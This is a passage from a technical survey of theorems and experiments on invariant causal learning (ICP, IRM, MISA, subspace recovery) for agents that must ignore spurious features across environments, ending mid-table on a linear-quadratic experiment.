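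The changes in Richens and Everitt's theorem are local interventions, which replace the value $v$ of a variable with $f(v)$, where $f$ doesn't depend on other variables. Examples include setting a variable to a constant and shifting all its values by the same amount. The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. Richens and Everitt show how to use an optimal policy for every mixture to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the ancestors of the agent's utility. This works for almost all tasks that meet their assumptions.

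Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, work through a small case that shows how the reconstruction operates. An agent earns 1 if its decision $D$ matches a binary variable $A$, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter wants to know whether another binary variable $B$ influences $A$. When $B$ is set to 0, $A$ is 0 with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this and can only watch the agent. The experimenter announces a mixture that sets $B$ to 0 with probability $q$ and sets $A$ to 1 otherwise. Decision 0 then earns $0.7q$ on average, and decision 1 earns $1 - 0.7q$. An optimal agent switches between them at

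$$q = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.7} = \frac57,$$

so the switching point reveals the 0.7. The same procedure with $B$ set to 1 reveals that $A$ is then 0 with probability only 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so $B$ must influence $A$.

If the policies are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. When the regret (the agent's shortfall from the best possible result) is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be lost. In this theorem, an agent has "learned" a causal model if someone could extract the model from its policies in this way. The agent's network need not contain anything that looks like a graph.

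| | Richens and Everitt | Training on a few environments |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent must handle | All mixtures of local interventions on every environment variable | A few, often to nuisance variables only |
| What the agent knows about a change | Exactly what changed | At most a label in training, and usually nothing at test |
| Performance | Near-optimal after every change | Known only in the environments tried |
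| Role of actions | No influence on the environment | Influence on later states |

Richens and Everitt tell the agent exactly what the change is to make its task easier. If the agent needs some knowledge even in this easier case, it also needs that knowledge when it has to work out the change itself.

They also assume that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan explain that if one policy were optimal under every shift, an agent could be perfectly robust without a causal model. The basic block MDP is very nearly this excluded case, because one policy based on the latent state is optimal in all of its environments. A dishwashing robot that only has to cope with new wallpaper needs to recognise plates and sinks, but it doesn't need to know what causes what in the kitchen, and the theorem doesn't imply that it does.

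By the theorem, an agent that has to be robust to every change in a much wider range needs a causal model, and Richens and Everitt note that it cannot learn one that its training data do not identify. Their example is a classifier that predicts a label $Y$ from features $X$. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in how common the disease is does not alter the distribution of symptoms given disease. If the features cause the label, a change in the features does not alter the distribution of the label given the features. Adapting the classifier correctly requires knowing which case applies, and data from a single environment generally cannot settle this without further assumptions.

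Later work has removed some of the premises. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also by Ceriscioli and Mohan, extends the result to tasks in which actions affect the environment, including partially observable MDPs. This brings the result much closer to reinforcement learning. But the algorithm in their workshop paper still requires an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, a full list of the variables, the exact utility function and the probabilities that govern the direct effects of the agent's decision.

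*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must have learned how that environment responds to its actions, while an agent that can adapt to many changes in the environment must have learned a causal model. The paper also proves that an optimal agent whose goal is only the immediate result need not have learned the transition probabilities.

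Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces near-optimal performance on every goal with good average performance on a set of test goals, and allows policies that choose at random. In each test the agent effectively bets on whether a given transition will occur more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts. When the agent observes the full state, its bets yield estimates of the transition probabilities. The average error of these estimates is at most

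$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret as a fraction of the best possible result, and $t_\gamma$ and $c(\gamma)$ depend on a constant $\gamma$ that one can choose between 0 and ½. Since $c(\gamma)$ is always below 1, the bound is never smaller than $\bar\delta$. That is weak when there are many states. With 100 states the average transition probability is 0.01, so estimating every probability as zero gives an average error of only 0.01. The bound is more informative than this only if the average regret is below 1%.

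Nayebi also points out that the transition probabilities generally don't determine the causal relations between parts of the state at the same moment. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes two situations that its test goals never separate.

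## What the proofs say about the number of environments

Each training environment can reveal spurious features that the others do not. The number of environments a method needs therefore depends on how many spurious features, or combinations of features, it has to rule out. In the proofs, this number ranges from two to several thousand environments.

### Choosing among observed variables

ICP can identify all the direct causes of the target if there is one undisturbed environment and, for each other variable, an environment that changes only that variable. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear causal models with normally distributed noise. The change can fix the variable at a value other than its usual average, or make its noise larger or smaller. With 20 candidate variables, this takes 21 environments. But two environments are enough for any number of candidates if the second changes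 the noise of all of them at once.

One environment can do so much because ICP does not need to know which change exposed a wrong set. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and $Y$ cause $X_2$, with

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \delta,$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ all have variance 1. A further environment raises the variance of $X_1$ to 4, or that of $\delta$ to 3, or both:

| Variables in the set | Only $X_1$ changes | Only $\delta$ changes | Both change |
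|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | passes | fails |
| $X_1$ | passes | passes | passes |
| $X_2$ | fails | fails | fails |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | passes | fails | fails |

When both change, the variance of $Y$ goes from 2 to 5, so the empty set fails. The best weight on $X_2$ goes from 0.67 to 0.63 when it is used alone, and from 0.5 to 0.25 when it is used with $X_1$, so both sets containing $X_2$ fail too. This leaves only the set containing $X_1$ alone.

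Simultaneous changes can also cancel. Suppose instead that $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, and the new environment raises the variance of $X_1$ from 1 to 2 while lowering that of $X_2$ from 2 to 1. The distribution of $Y$ stays the same, so the empty set passes the test and ICP returns the empty set. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but the result for two environments has to exclude it. Near-cancellation matters more in practice, because the test needs a lot of data to detect the small remaining difference.

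A new kitchen probably differs from the old one in many ways at once. These differences seem to make the second condition easy to meet, but the more there are, the harder it is to be sure that the target's own mechanism has stayed the same.

### Learned linear features

An encoder can combine the observed numbers in infinitely many ways, so it has many more ways to go wrong than a method that picks variables from a list. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a bound for observations of $d$ numbers that are a linear mixture of causal and spurious variables. If a linear encoder has rank $r$, meaning that its features carry $r$ independent numbers, then a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint in training satisfies it in every environment, provided that the training environments differ enough and

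$$|\mathcal E| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}.$$

For any candidate predictor, the average product of its error with each observed number gives one vector of length $d$ per environment. The predictor satisfies the IRM constraint only if the encoder maps all these vectors to zero, and an encoder of rank $r$ maps only a space of $d - r$ dimensions to zero. If the predictor is wrong and the environments are diverse, the vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so the encoder cannot map them all to zero. The $d/r$ environments beyond $d - r$ are needed because a wrong predictor has $d$ adjustable weights, which could otherwise be chosen to fit the vectors into a smaller space.

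With 20 observed numbers, the bound is more than 21 environments for an encoder of rank 4 and more than 12 for one of rank 10. For an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image and 50 features, the bound is more than 7,147, even if the mixture were linear.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They used three in one simulation with 20 inputs, half of them spurious. They suspect that in problems where two are enough, only the causal features can give matching predictions in two different environments, but they leave open which problems have this property. In the two-bit example, the scalar penalty's false solutions remain however many environments are used.

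*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also points out that the bound applies to an encoder of a given rank, but nothing in the IRM objective determines which rank training will produce. The bound also does not show what happens with fewer environments.

### A threshold at the number of spurious dimensions

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* fills in both sides for a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The causal features $z_c$ and the $d_s$ spurious features $z_e$ are normally distributed around averages that change sign with the label:

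$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. The learner observes a linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment.

The paper's main theorem shows that with more than $d_s$ environments, any useful linear features that satisfy the IRM constraint exclude the spurious ones. With $d_s$ environments or fewer, some features that satisfy the constraint include spurious information and have a lower training risk than the correct predictor, so IRM selects them instead.

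A case with two spurious dimensions shows how this happens. Suppose a robot has to decide whether a plate is dirty ($y = 1$) or clean ($y = -1$), and both are equally common. It has one causal feature, with average $0.5y$ and variance 1, and two spurious sensors:

| Kitchen | First sensor's average, dirty plate | Second sensor's average, dirty plate | Noise variance of each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
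| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For clean plates the averages have the opposite sign. If a feature has average $my$ and variance $v$, the log-odds that the plate is dirty (the logarithm of the probability that it is dirty divided by the probability that it is clean) are $2m/v$ times the feature. The first sensor's weight is therefore 4 in kitchen A and 0 in kitchen B, and the second sensor's is 0 in A and 3 in B, so neither weight is invariant.

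But three times the first sensor plus four times the second satisfies the IRM constraint, although this sum consists entirely of spurious information. In kitchen A the sum has average 6 and variance $9 + 16 = 25$, which gives a weight of $12/25 = 0.48$. In kitchen B it has average 12 and variance 50, which gives the same weight, $24/50 = 0.48$. By itself the sum classifies 88% of plates correctly in kitchen A and 96% in B, compared with 69% for the causal feature. A predictor that uses both does better still, with 90% in A and 96% in B. If the first sensor's relation to the plates reverses in a kitchen otherwise like A, this predictor's accuracy drops to 18%.

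Such a sum always exists for two kitchens with linearly independent averages, because each kitchen imposes one equation and there are two sensor weights to choose. Kitchen C adds a third equation, and the sum fails there because its average of 14 and variance of 75 give it a weight of 0.37.

However, three kitchens are not quite enough in this example. Take twice the causal feature plus both sensors:

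| Kitchen | Average, dirty plate | Variance | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + 2 = 3$ | $4 + 2 = 6$ | 1 | 89% |
| B | $1 + 3 = 4$ | $4 + 4 = 8$ | 1 | 92% |
| C | $1 + 4 = 5$ | $4 + 6 = 10$ | 1 | 94% |

This mixture satisfies the constraint in all three kitchens and predicts better than the causal feature in each, so IRM would still choose a predictor that relies on the sensors. The theorem excludes such cases with a technical condition on the variances, and the paper treats the exceptions as having probability zero. But the condition can never hold with exactly $d_s + 1$ environments. The averages then satisfy only one linear relation, so the ratio that should differ between environments is the same in all of them. The proof works with $d_s + 2$ or more environments, so a fourth kitchen would rule out the mixture unless it happened to fit the same pattern. If the sensors'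 noise variance is the same in every kitchen, $d_s + 1$ environments are enough.

The paper's simulation, with three causal and six spurious dimensions, still showed the predicted jump. The causal features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as nothing changed. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched pooled training and failed when the spurious relations reversed. With more than six, it did far better under reversal. It occasionally found the invariant solution with only six environments, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that training has trouble finding. The same may be true of mixtures like the one above. Training was unstable, and IRM often fell back to the pooled solution unless the penalty and learning rate were carefully tuned.

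### Nonlinear encoders

For nonlinear encoders, counting dimensions no longer gives the number of environments needed. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs an encoder that outputs only the causal features when an input's spurious values fall within a ball around any training environment's average spurious values, and outputs all features otherwise.

Suppose there are 100 spurious dimensions with noise variance 1. The balls can be large enough that fewer than four in a million training observations fall outside them, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. On training data, the encoder behaves almost exactly like the correct one. But if a new environment's average is at least 44 units from those of ten training environments and from their mirror images, more than 99.9% of its observations fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as the one from pooled training.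 If the spurious relations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets more than 97% of the new environment's labels wrong.

The result requires the test environment to be quite far from the training environments. A distance of 44 units over 100 dimensions is about 4.4 standard deviations of noise in each dimension. The proof also shows only that such an encoder exists, and ordinary training might never produce one with such sharp boundaries. But the construction works for any number of training environments, as long as they don't come close to covering the range of possible ones. If they do cover it, pooled training should work about as well as invariance training.

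More positive results for nonlinear mixtures require environments that intervene on each latent variable separately. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) requires one such environment per latent variable plus one with no intervention, and assumes linear causal relations and normally distributed noise among the latent variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions but requires two environments per latent variable. For 20 latent variables, the totals are 21 and 40. These methods recover every latent variable and the causal graph, which is more than an agent needs to ignore spurious features.

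### Getting by with fewer environments

A method can need fewer than a linear number of environments if it uses more of the information they provide. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the same classification model. Its method looks directly for the directions in which the environments differ, removes them, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

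The simplest version compares averages. In the example, the average observation for a dirty plate (causal feature, first sensor, second sensor) is $(0.5, 2, 0)$ in kitchen A, $(0.5, 0, 3)$ in B and $(0.5, 2, 2)$ in C. These averages differ only in the sensor features, and two of the differences span both sensor directions. Three kitchens are therefore enough, even with the variances for which IRM fails. The method works equally well if the robot sees only a linear mixture of the three features. Standard principal component analysis finds the directions, which avoids a difficult optimization problem.

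With several classes, environments can be compared within each class, so $C$ classes and $|\mathcal E|$ environments give up to $C(|\mathcal E| - 1)$ useful directions. The method needs at least $d_s$ of them. Another version compares covariances. Between kitchens A and B, the variance of each sensor's noise rises by 1 while the causal feature's variance stays the same, so subtracting A's covariance matrix from B's reveals both sensor directions at once.

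| Version | Environments needed | With 16 spurious dimensions | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | $d_s + 1$ | 17 | The causal features have the same average for each class in every environment |
| Averages, $C$ classes | $\lceil d_s/C \rceil + 1$ | 3 with ten classes | The environments also shift different classes in different directions |
| Covariances | 2 | 2 | The noise changes in every spurious direction and in no causal one |

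The requirements are easy to violate. If a brighter lamp shifts the images of all ten classes in the same way, the extra classes add no information. If only one of the 16 spurious variables becomes noisier, the covariances identify only that variable. When the noise levels in the two environments are close, sampling error can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues combine several pairs of environments in practice.

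The first requirement is the most worrying for an agent. If the dirty plates in one kitchen are much dirtier than those in the other, the causal feature has a different average in each kitchen, and the method removes the feature as spurious. The classifier term in nonlinear MISA has the same weakness, but IRM in principle does not.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed to the order of $\log d_s$. Its algorithm works in rounds, each of which uses a few new environments to discard a fixed share of the remaining spurious dimensions. The result requires that the covariances of the spurious features vary between environments in a sufficiently random way, and that the distribution of the causal features within each class stay fixed.

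### Diversity instead of a count

The counts so far leave out how strongly the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, include this in their theorems. They consider $d$ observed features that contain a $k$-dimensional invariant subspace, and ask when a learner can find that subspace. In the setting of their most detailed results, the target depends on the invariant part, and each spurious feature is an effect of the target whose strength varies by environment:

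$$Y = w \cdot X_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad X_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \eta.$$

They measure diversity with a separation parameter, $\gamma_{\text{sep}}$. In general, it measures how far the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones, differs between environments, for whichever spurious feature differs most. In this setting it reduces to a simple range:

$$\gamma_{\text{sep}} = \max_j \left( \max_e \mu_{e,j} - \min_e \mu_{e,j} \right).$$

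If one spurious feature has strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three environments and no other feature varies more, $\gamma_{\text{sep}}$ is 0.6.

If the strengths are identical in all environments, every subspace passes any test of invariance, and the learner cannot identify the right one even with unlimited data. A positive $\gamma_{\text{sep}}$ does not guarantee that it can, because $\gamma_{\text{sep}}$ reflects only the feature that varies most. For example, the wallpaper may differ greatly between kitchens while the tap is to the left of the sink in all of them.

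For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also require the differences between the vectors $\mu_e$ to span all $d - k$ spurious dimensions, which they call a full-rank condition. With $|\mathcal E|$ environments there are at most $|\mathcal E| - 1$ independent differences, so the condition needs at least $d - k + 1$ environments, again one more than the number of spurious dimensions.

Fewer environments cannot be enough in this setting if invariance is the only criterion, although they say fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the differences between environments leave out a spurious direction, its relation to the target is the same in every environment, so the learner could replace an invariant direction with it and still pass the invariance test. Fewer environments can work if the learner also selects for predictive power and the left-out directions carry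 no information about the target. If they do carry information, as a tap that never moves might, selecting for predictive power favors keeping them.

#### How much data

Once the environments are diverse in every direction, the question becomes how much data each of them must supply. Zhou and colleagues find a critical sample size per environment,

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma_{\text{sep}}^2},$$

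where $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace. With fewer than half this many samples, every method has a large error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,|\mathcal E|\,\gamma_{\text{sep}}^2}.$$

The theorem assumes that the environments are diverse in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments. When this assumption holds, doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. The required data falls to a quarter if $\gamma_{\text{sep}}$ doubles.

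In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues hid four invariant features among 20 and measured what fraction of the four an algorithm selected. They used four environments unless stated otherwise, and changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
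| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The accuracy of 0.20 at a separation of 0.1 is what picking four of the 20 features at random would give on average, so the algorithm had learned nothing. It made no mistakes at a separation of 0.6. By the formula, increasing the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts the critical sample size by a factor of 36.

The full-rank condition would require 17 environments for this problem, but four were enough, probably because the algorithm chose from a list of 20 features instead of searching all possible combinations. A single spurious feature can be detected as soon as its correlation with the target differs between two environments. The simulations therefore support the importance of diversity, but they don't test the count of $d - k + 1$.

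In experiments on coloured digits, colour is the spurious feature. When the relation between colour and label went from being the same in both training environments to being very different, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 61% to 84% with IRM and from 54% to 76% with pooled training. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data. IRM was also seven points ahead of pooled training when the relation was the same in both environments. Comparing the environments could not have revealed anything about colour in that case, so IRM's penalty must have helped in some other way.

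Zhou and colleagues also tested photographs of faces and birds, but in those tests the "high diversity" setting removed the spurious bias that the environments shared. Pooled training should improve without that bias, and it did, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the environments need to differ.

Based on these proofs, a user can check whether the environments vary enough before blaming the algorithm. The user trains an ordinary network on the pooled data, computes each learned feature's correlation with the target in every environment, and takes the range of each feature's correlations across environments. If the median range across features is small, collecting more varied environments will probably help more than collecting more data from the existing ones. A large median can be falsely reassuring, however, because one spurious feature's correlation may stay constant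 while those of 99 other features vary.

#### Hard problems with two environments

Even with enough data and diversity, there may be no fast way to find the invariant features. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with two environments in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data, while every fast algorithm fails if a certain assumption is true. ("Moderate" and "fast" mean that the samples and the running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

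Zhou and colleagues assume that it is hard to find a small group of variables, hidden among many others, whose weighted sum predicts the target. This problem does not involve environments. They copy it into each of two environments and add one spurious feature whose relation to the target differs between the two. An algorithm that found the invariant direction would also find the hidden group, which contradicts the assumption.

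The difficulty in this construction comes almost entirely from prediction. The added feature is easy to spot because its covariance with the target differs between the two environments. Zhou and colleagues also say that their assumption does not follow from the field's standard conjectures. Gu and colleagues' NP-hardness result is stronger in both respects, because it rests on a widely held belief and places the difficulty in the search for invariance itself. Both results concern specially constructed problems, so neither shows that typical problems are hard. In simulations loosely inspired by the construction, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method.

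### Can more samples replace more environments?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that for block MDPs the total amount of data matters and the number of environments does not. Their argument starts from a bound on how far the values computed with a learned model can be from the true ones. For a policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the true expected return after action $a$ in observation $x$, and $\bar Q^\pi$ the learned model's version. Then

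$$\left| Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a) \right| \le \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L$ limits how quickly the value changes with the features. $J_R^\infty$ is the model's largest reward error, and $J_D^\infty$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next features.

They then treat the two errors as ordinary prediction errors. Known results for neural networks bound such errors by a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ can be the total number of samples across all environments. They present this as an improvement on earlier bounds, which depend on the number of environments.

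The bound on values is correct, but the second step doesn't follow. $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the largest errors over all possible observations, including those from environments the agent has never seen. The $1/\sqrt n$ results concern the average error on new samples from the same distribution as the training data. A small average does not imply a small maximum, and data from the training kitchens provide no estimate of the error in a different kitchen.

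The thermostat from the previous section shows the size of the gap. Its reading $x_m$ was always 1 in training, so the learned predictor $s + x_m + 1$ matches the true reward $s + 2$ exactly there, however many samples the agent has. If the reading can be 4 in another kitchen, the reward error there is 3, so $J_R^\infty$ is at least 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is then at least 300.

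More environments would help with this problem. Suppose the thermostat reading fluctuates in 5% of all kitchens and the training kitchens are chosen at random. The chance that none of them has a fluctuating thermostat is 90% with two kitchens, 36% with 20 and 0.6% with 100. Taking more samples from each kitchen does not change these chances, provided there are already enough to notice the fluctuation.

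Another theorem by Zhang and colleagues deals with unseen environments more openly. If the learned dynamics model has an expected error below $\delta$ in every training state, its expected error in a new environment with the same abstract dynamics is at most

$$\delta + 2L\,W_1,$$

where $L$ now limits how quickly the dynamics change with the features, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of encoded states in the old and new environments. If the encoder keeps the wallpaper, new wallpaper makes $W_1$ large. If the encoder removes it, only differences in which states the agent visits remain. The number of environments doesn't appear in this bound either, but the user needs observations from the new environment to estimate $W_1$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

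### From independent samples to sequences

Most of these proofs assume that samples are independent, but an agent's observations come in sequences. The results for ICP, which linear MISA already applies to sequences, carry over best because ICP's guarantee depends only on the tests being valid for the full set of causes, including the action. In a Markov process, the noise left after accounting for that set is independent from one step to the next. The usual tests should therefore be approximately valid for it in a long enough sequence, even though neighbouring observations resemble each other.

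The IRM bound depends only on averages within each environment, which the agent can estimate from correlated observations if it has enough of them. The bound also allows the distributions of the causal variables to differ across environments. Applying it to the reward or the next state seems reasonable when the relations are linear. The expected return is a less suitable target because it changes with the policy.

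The proofs of the IRM threshold and the subspace-recovery counts both require the causal features to have the same distribution for each label in every environment. An agent that behaves differently in two kitchens breaks this assumption, even if the kitchens differ only in their wallpaper. Both proofs also assume unlimited data, so correlation between samples is not the main obstacle to applying them.

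The critical sample size of Zhou and colleagues is the hardest to transfer because it is measured in independent samples. If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 10,000 frames estimate an average only about as precisely as 530 independent ones. Their theorem also requires the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment.

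## Controlled experiments with planted spurious features

In a controlled experiment, a researcher takes a task that an agent can already learn, adds a spurious feature to the observation, and trains the agent in a few environments that differ in how the feature behaves. In the test environment, the feature takes a new value or has a new relation to the state. The researcher knows which part of the observation is spurious, so an agent that never sees that part can serve as a baseline.

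Zhang and colleagues tested MISA in four experiments of this kind. They published the results as curves without tables, so the comparisons below rank the methods but don't give the size of the gaps between them.

### Features that add no information

The simplest experiment is the three-variable simulation mentioned earlier, in which $x_3$ is a delayed, noisy copy of $x_2$. From three training environments that differed in the noise on each variable, linear MISA selected $x_1$ and $x_2$. Zhang and colleagues then fitted one linear predictor to those two variables and another to all three, and tested both in environments that forced $x_3$ to new values. The predictor that used $x_3$ made large errors, while the other was unaffected.

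But the correct weight on $x_3$ is zero, so the damage comes from sampling error. If all the noise has variance 1, a regression on 1,000 observations typically misestimates this weight by about 0.022. Setting $x_3$ to 100 while $x_2$ is near zero then shifts the prediction by about 2.2, which is more than the noise. With 100,000 observations, the shift is about 0.22. Pooled training would therefore also do well on this test with enough data, unless $x_3$ took a very extreme value.

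The second experiment uses images from Cheetah Run, a simulated task in which a two-legged animal must run fast. Zhang and colleagues trained nonlinear MISA on two environments with random background colours and measured the error of its learned model in two others. Over 10 seeds (training runs with different random starting points), MISA had a lower error than a single model trained on the pooled data. The IRM version started with a much higher error, which fell slowly, and they found it very sensitive to tuning.

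MISA did worse when trained on only one environment. With one environment, the classifier has only one possible answer, so the entropy term has no effect. The comparison with pooled training is harder to interpret. MISA has a separate nuisance encoder and dynamics model for each environment, which the pooled model lacks. The paper doesn't report a version of MISA without the classifier, so the advantage could come from either the classifier or these separate components.

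Sonar and colleagues also used colour as a nuisance feature. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. They trained it on 48 room layouts, half with red keys and half with green ones, and tested it with grey keys. The agent receives colours as integers (red is 0, green is 1 and grey is 5), so grey is far outside the training range. They compared invariant policy optimization with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trained on all the layouts together.

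Invariant policy optimization and PPO both earned an average reward of 0.94 with red and green keys. With grey keys, invariant policy optimization averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over 10 seeds, while PPO averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The averages differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, but the difference in consistency is clearer. However, Sonar and colleagues used half PPO's learning rate for their own method, which may explain part of either difference.

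A more recent test, *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), uses neither rewards nor environment labels to learn features. Its agents learn a set of skills with distinguishable outcomes, which should make their features reflect only what the agent can control. In three tasks with added noise dimensions, the features varied at least about 1,000 times more with the controllable parts of the state than with the irrelevant ones. This is strong evidence that the method filters out noise unrelated to the agent, but not that it would filter out a rescaled copy of a pole's angle, which responds to the agent's actions just as the angle does. The method could also drop a traffic light, which a driver can't control but has to obey.

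### Changed camera angles

In their third experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an expert on the true state of Cheetah Run and recorded its behaviour from two camera angles. Imitators learned from these recordings and were then tested on predicting the expert's actions from a third angle. MISA's test error rose as training continued, but much more slowly than the errors of imitators trained on one angle or on pooled data. Apparently all of them were fitting details of the training views, and MISA slowed this without preventing it.

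Moving the camera changes every pixel that shows the animal, so an encoder can't simply discard the camera angle as it could discard the background. It has to recognise a familiar posture in a view it has never seen, and features that agree across two views may still fail in a third.

The experiment also measures errors in single actions, which can understate the effect of accumulated mistakes. Bica and colleagues instead had their imitators play the video game BeamRider. They recorded an expert playing, rotated the frames 10 degrees to the left in one training environment and 10 degrees to the right in the other, and tested on upright frames. The imitator trained with their method, invariant causal imitation learning, earned higher returns than the others. The test was fairly easy, since the upright view lies halfway between the two training views.

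### Rescaled copies and the environment label

The earlier example of a sensor and its rescaled copy comes from the fourth MISA experiment. Zhang and colleagues used the same multipliers, 1 and 2 in training and 3 at test, in a version of cart-pole where the agent must first swing the pole up. They trained the agent with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Over 10 seeds, MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than SAC on pooled data or SAC with an IRM penalty on the critic.

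However, the observation also contained the environment's label. In the earlier linear analysis, which had no label, pooled training did almost as well at test as the sensor alone. A flexible learner that sees the label can find a different solution. Suppose the label $\ell$ is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Then

$$\hat s = z\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{2}\right)$$

recovers the state variable $s$ exactly from the copy $z$ in both. At test, where $z = 3s$, the result depends on the label:

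| Label at test | Estimate of $s$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3s$ | 4 |
| 1 | $1.5s$ | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Even the smallest of these errors is about 18 times the error of pooled training without the label. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they coded the label or what value it had at test. If the labels were 1 and 2 in training and 3 at test, a network that learned to divide the copy by the label would pass the test, but nothing in training favours division over other formulas that fit the first two values.

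IRM has the same problem. The rescaled copy predicts perfectly in both training environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than the noisy sensor. The spurious solution has a lower IRM loss here, so better tuning wouldn't help.

Nonlinear MISA would be vulnerable too if its encoder could multiply the copy by a function of the label. The result would have the same distribution in both environments, provided that the agent visited the same states, so the classifier could not tell them apart. But in this experiment the encoder is a single linear layer. It can pass on the label or the unscaled copy, and the classifier can identify the environment from either. MISA's success may therefore depend on the simplicity of its encoder.

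An additional result points to the label as well. Zhang and colleagues found that SAC failed even when they added no noise to the original variable. Without a label, a linear predictor could then be exact in both training environments only by giving the copy no weight. With the label, many exact solutions use the copy. (SAC's networks aren't linear, so this is only suggestive.)

The experiment should also have tested pooled SAC without the label. It shows that MISA can discard a label and a copy together, but not that pooled training generally fails on rescaled copies. The label is somewhat artificial, but real environments can contain similar cues. For example, a robot could identify which of two kitchens it is in from their different wallpaper, and a flexible network could use that information to correct a miscalibrated sensor.

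Later experiments repeated the basic design. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adds a penalty on differences in error between environments:

$$\sum_e R^e + \beta\, \operatorname{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^m),$$

where $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$, $m$ is the number of environments and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its experimenters added spurious features to two other simulated tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. Averaged over 10 runs, the penalty gave better results than IRM or pooled training.

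Bica and colleagues applied the design to imitation in cart-pole, two-link pendulum and lunar lander tasks. They copied three state variables, multiplied the copies by 1 and 2 in training, and drew the test multipliers at random between $-1$ and 1. They too included an environment label. Each imitator learned from 1 to 20 expert recordings per environment, and they averaged its return over 300 new episodes. Their method consistently did better than four standard imitation methods. Adding an IRM penalty to those four generally did not improve them and made training less stable.

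Bica and colleagues' encoder had hidden layers, so in principle it could have used the label to rescale the copies. Training evidently didn't produce that solution, perhaps because they kept the original variables free of noise. In cart-pole, they also removed the terms of their loss one at a time, and removing the classifier term hurt performance most. The Cheetah Run experiment provides no such evidence about the classifier. When they raised the number of spurious variables from 3 to 12, their method continued to perform well while ordinary imitation became much worse.

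### From two environments to ten

All of these tests have two or three training environments. Sonar and colleagues varied the number in a linear-quadratic problem, in which the state evolves linearly and the agent pays a cost that grows with the squares of the state and the action. The observation has the stable and unstable blocks described earlier. The table shows the average cost in a new environment over 10 seeds:

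| Training environments | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97.7 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
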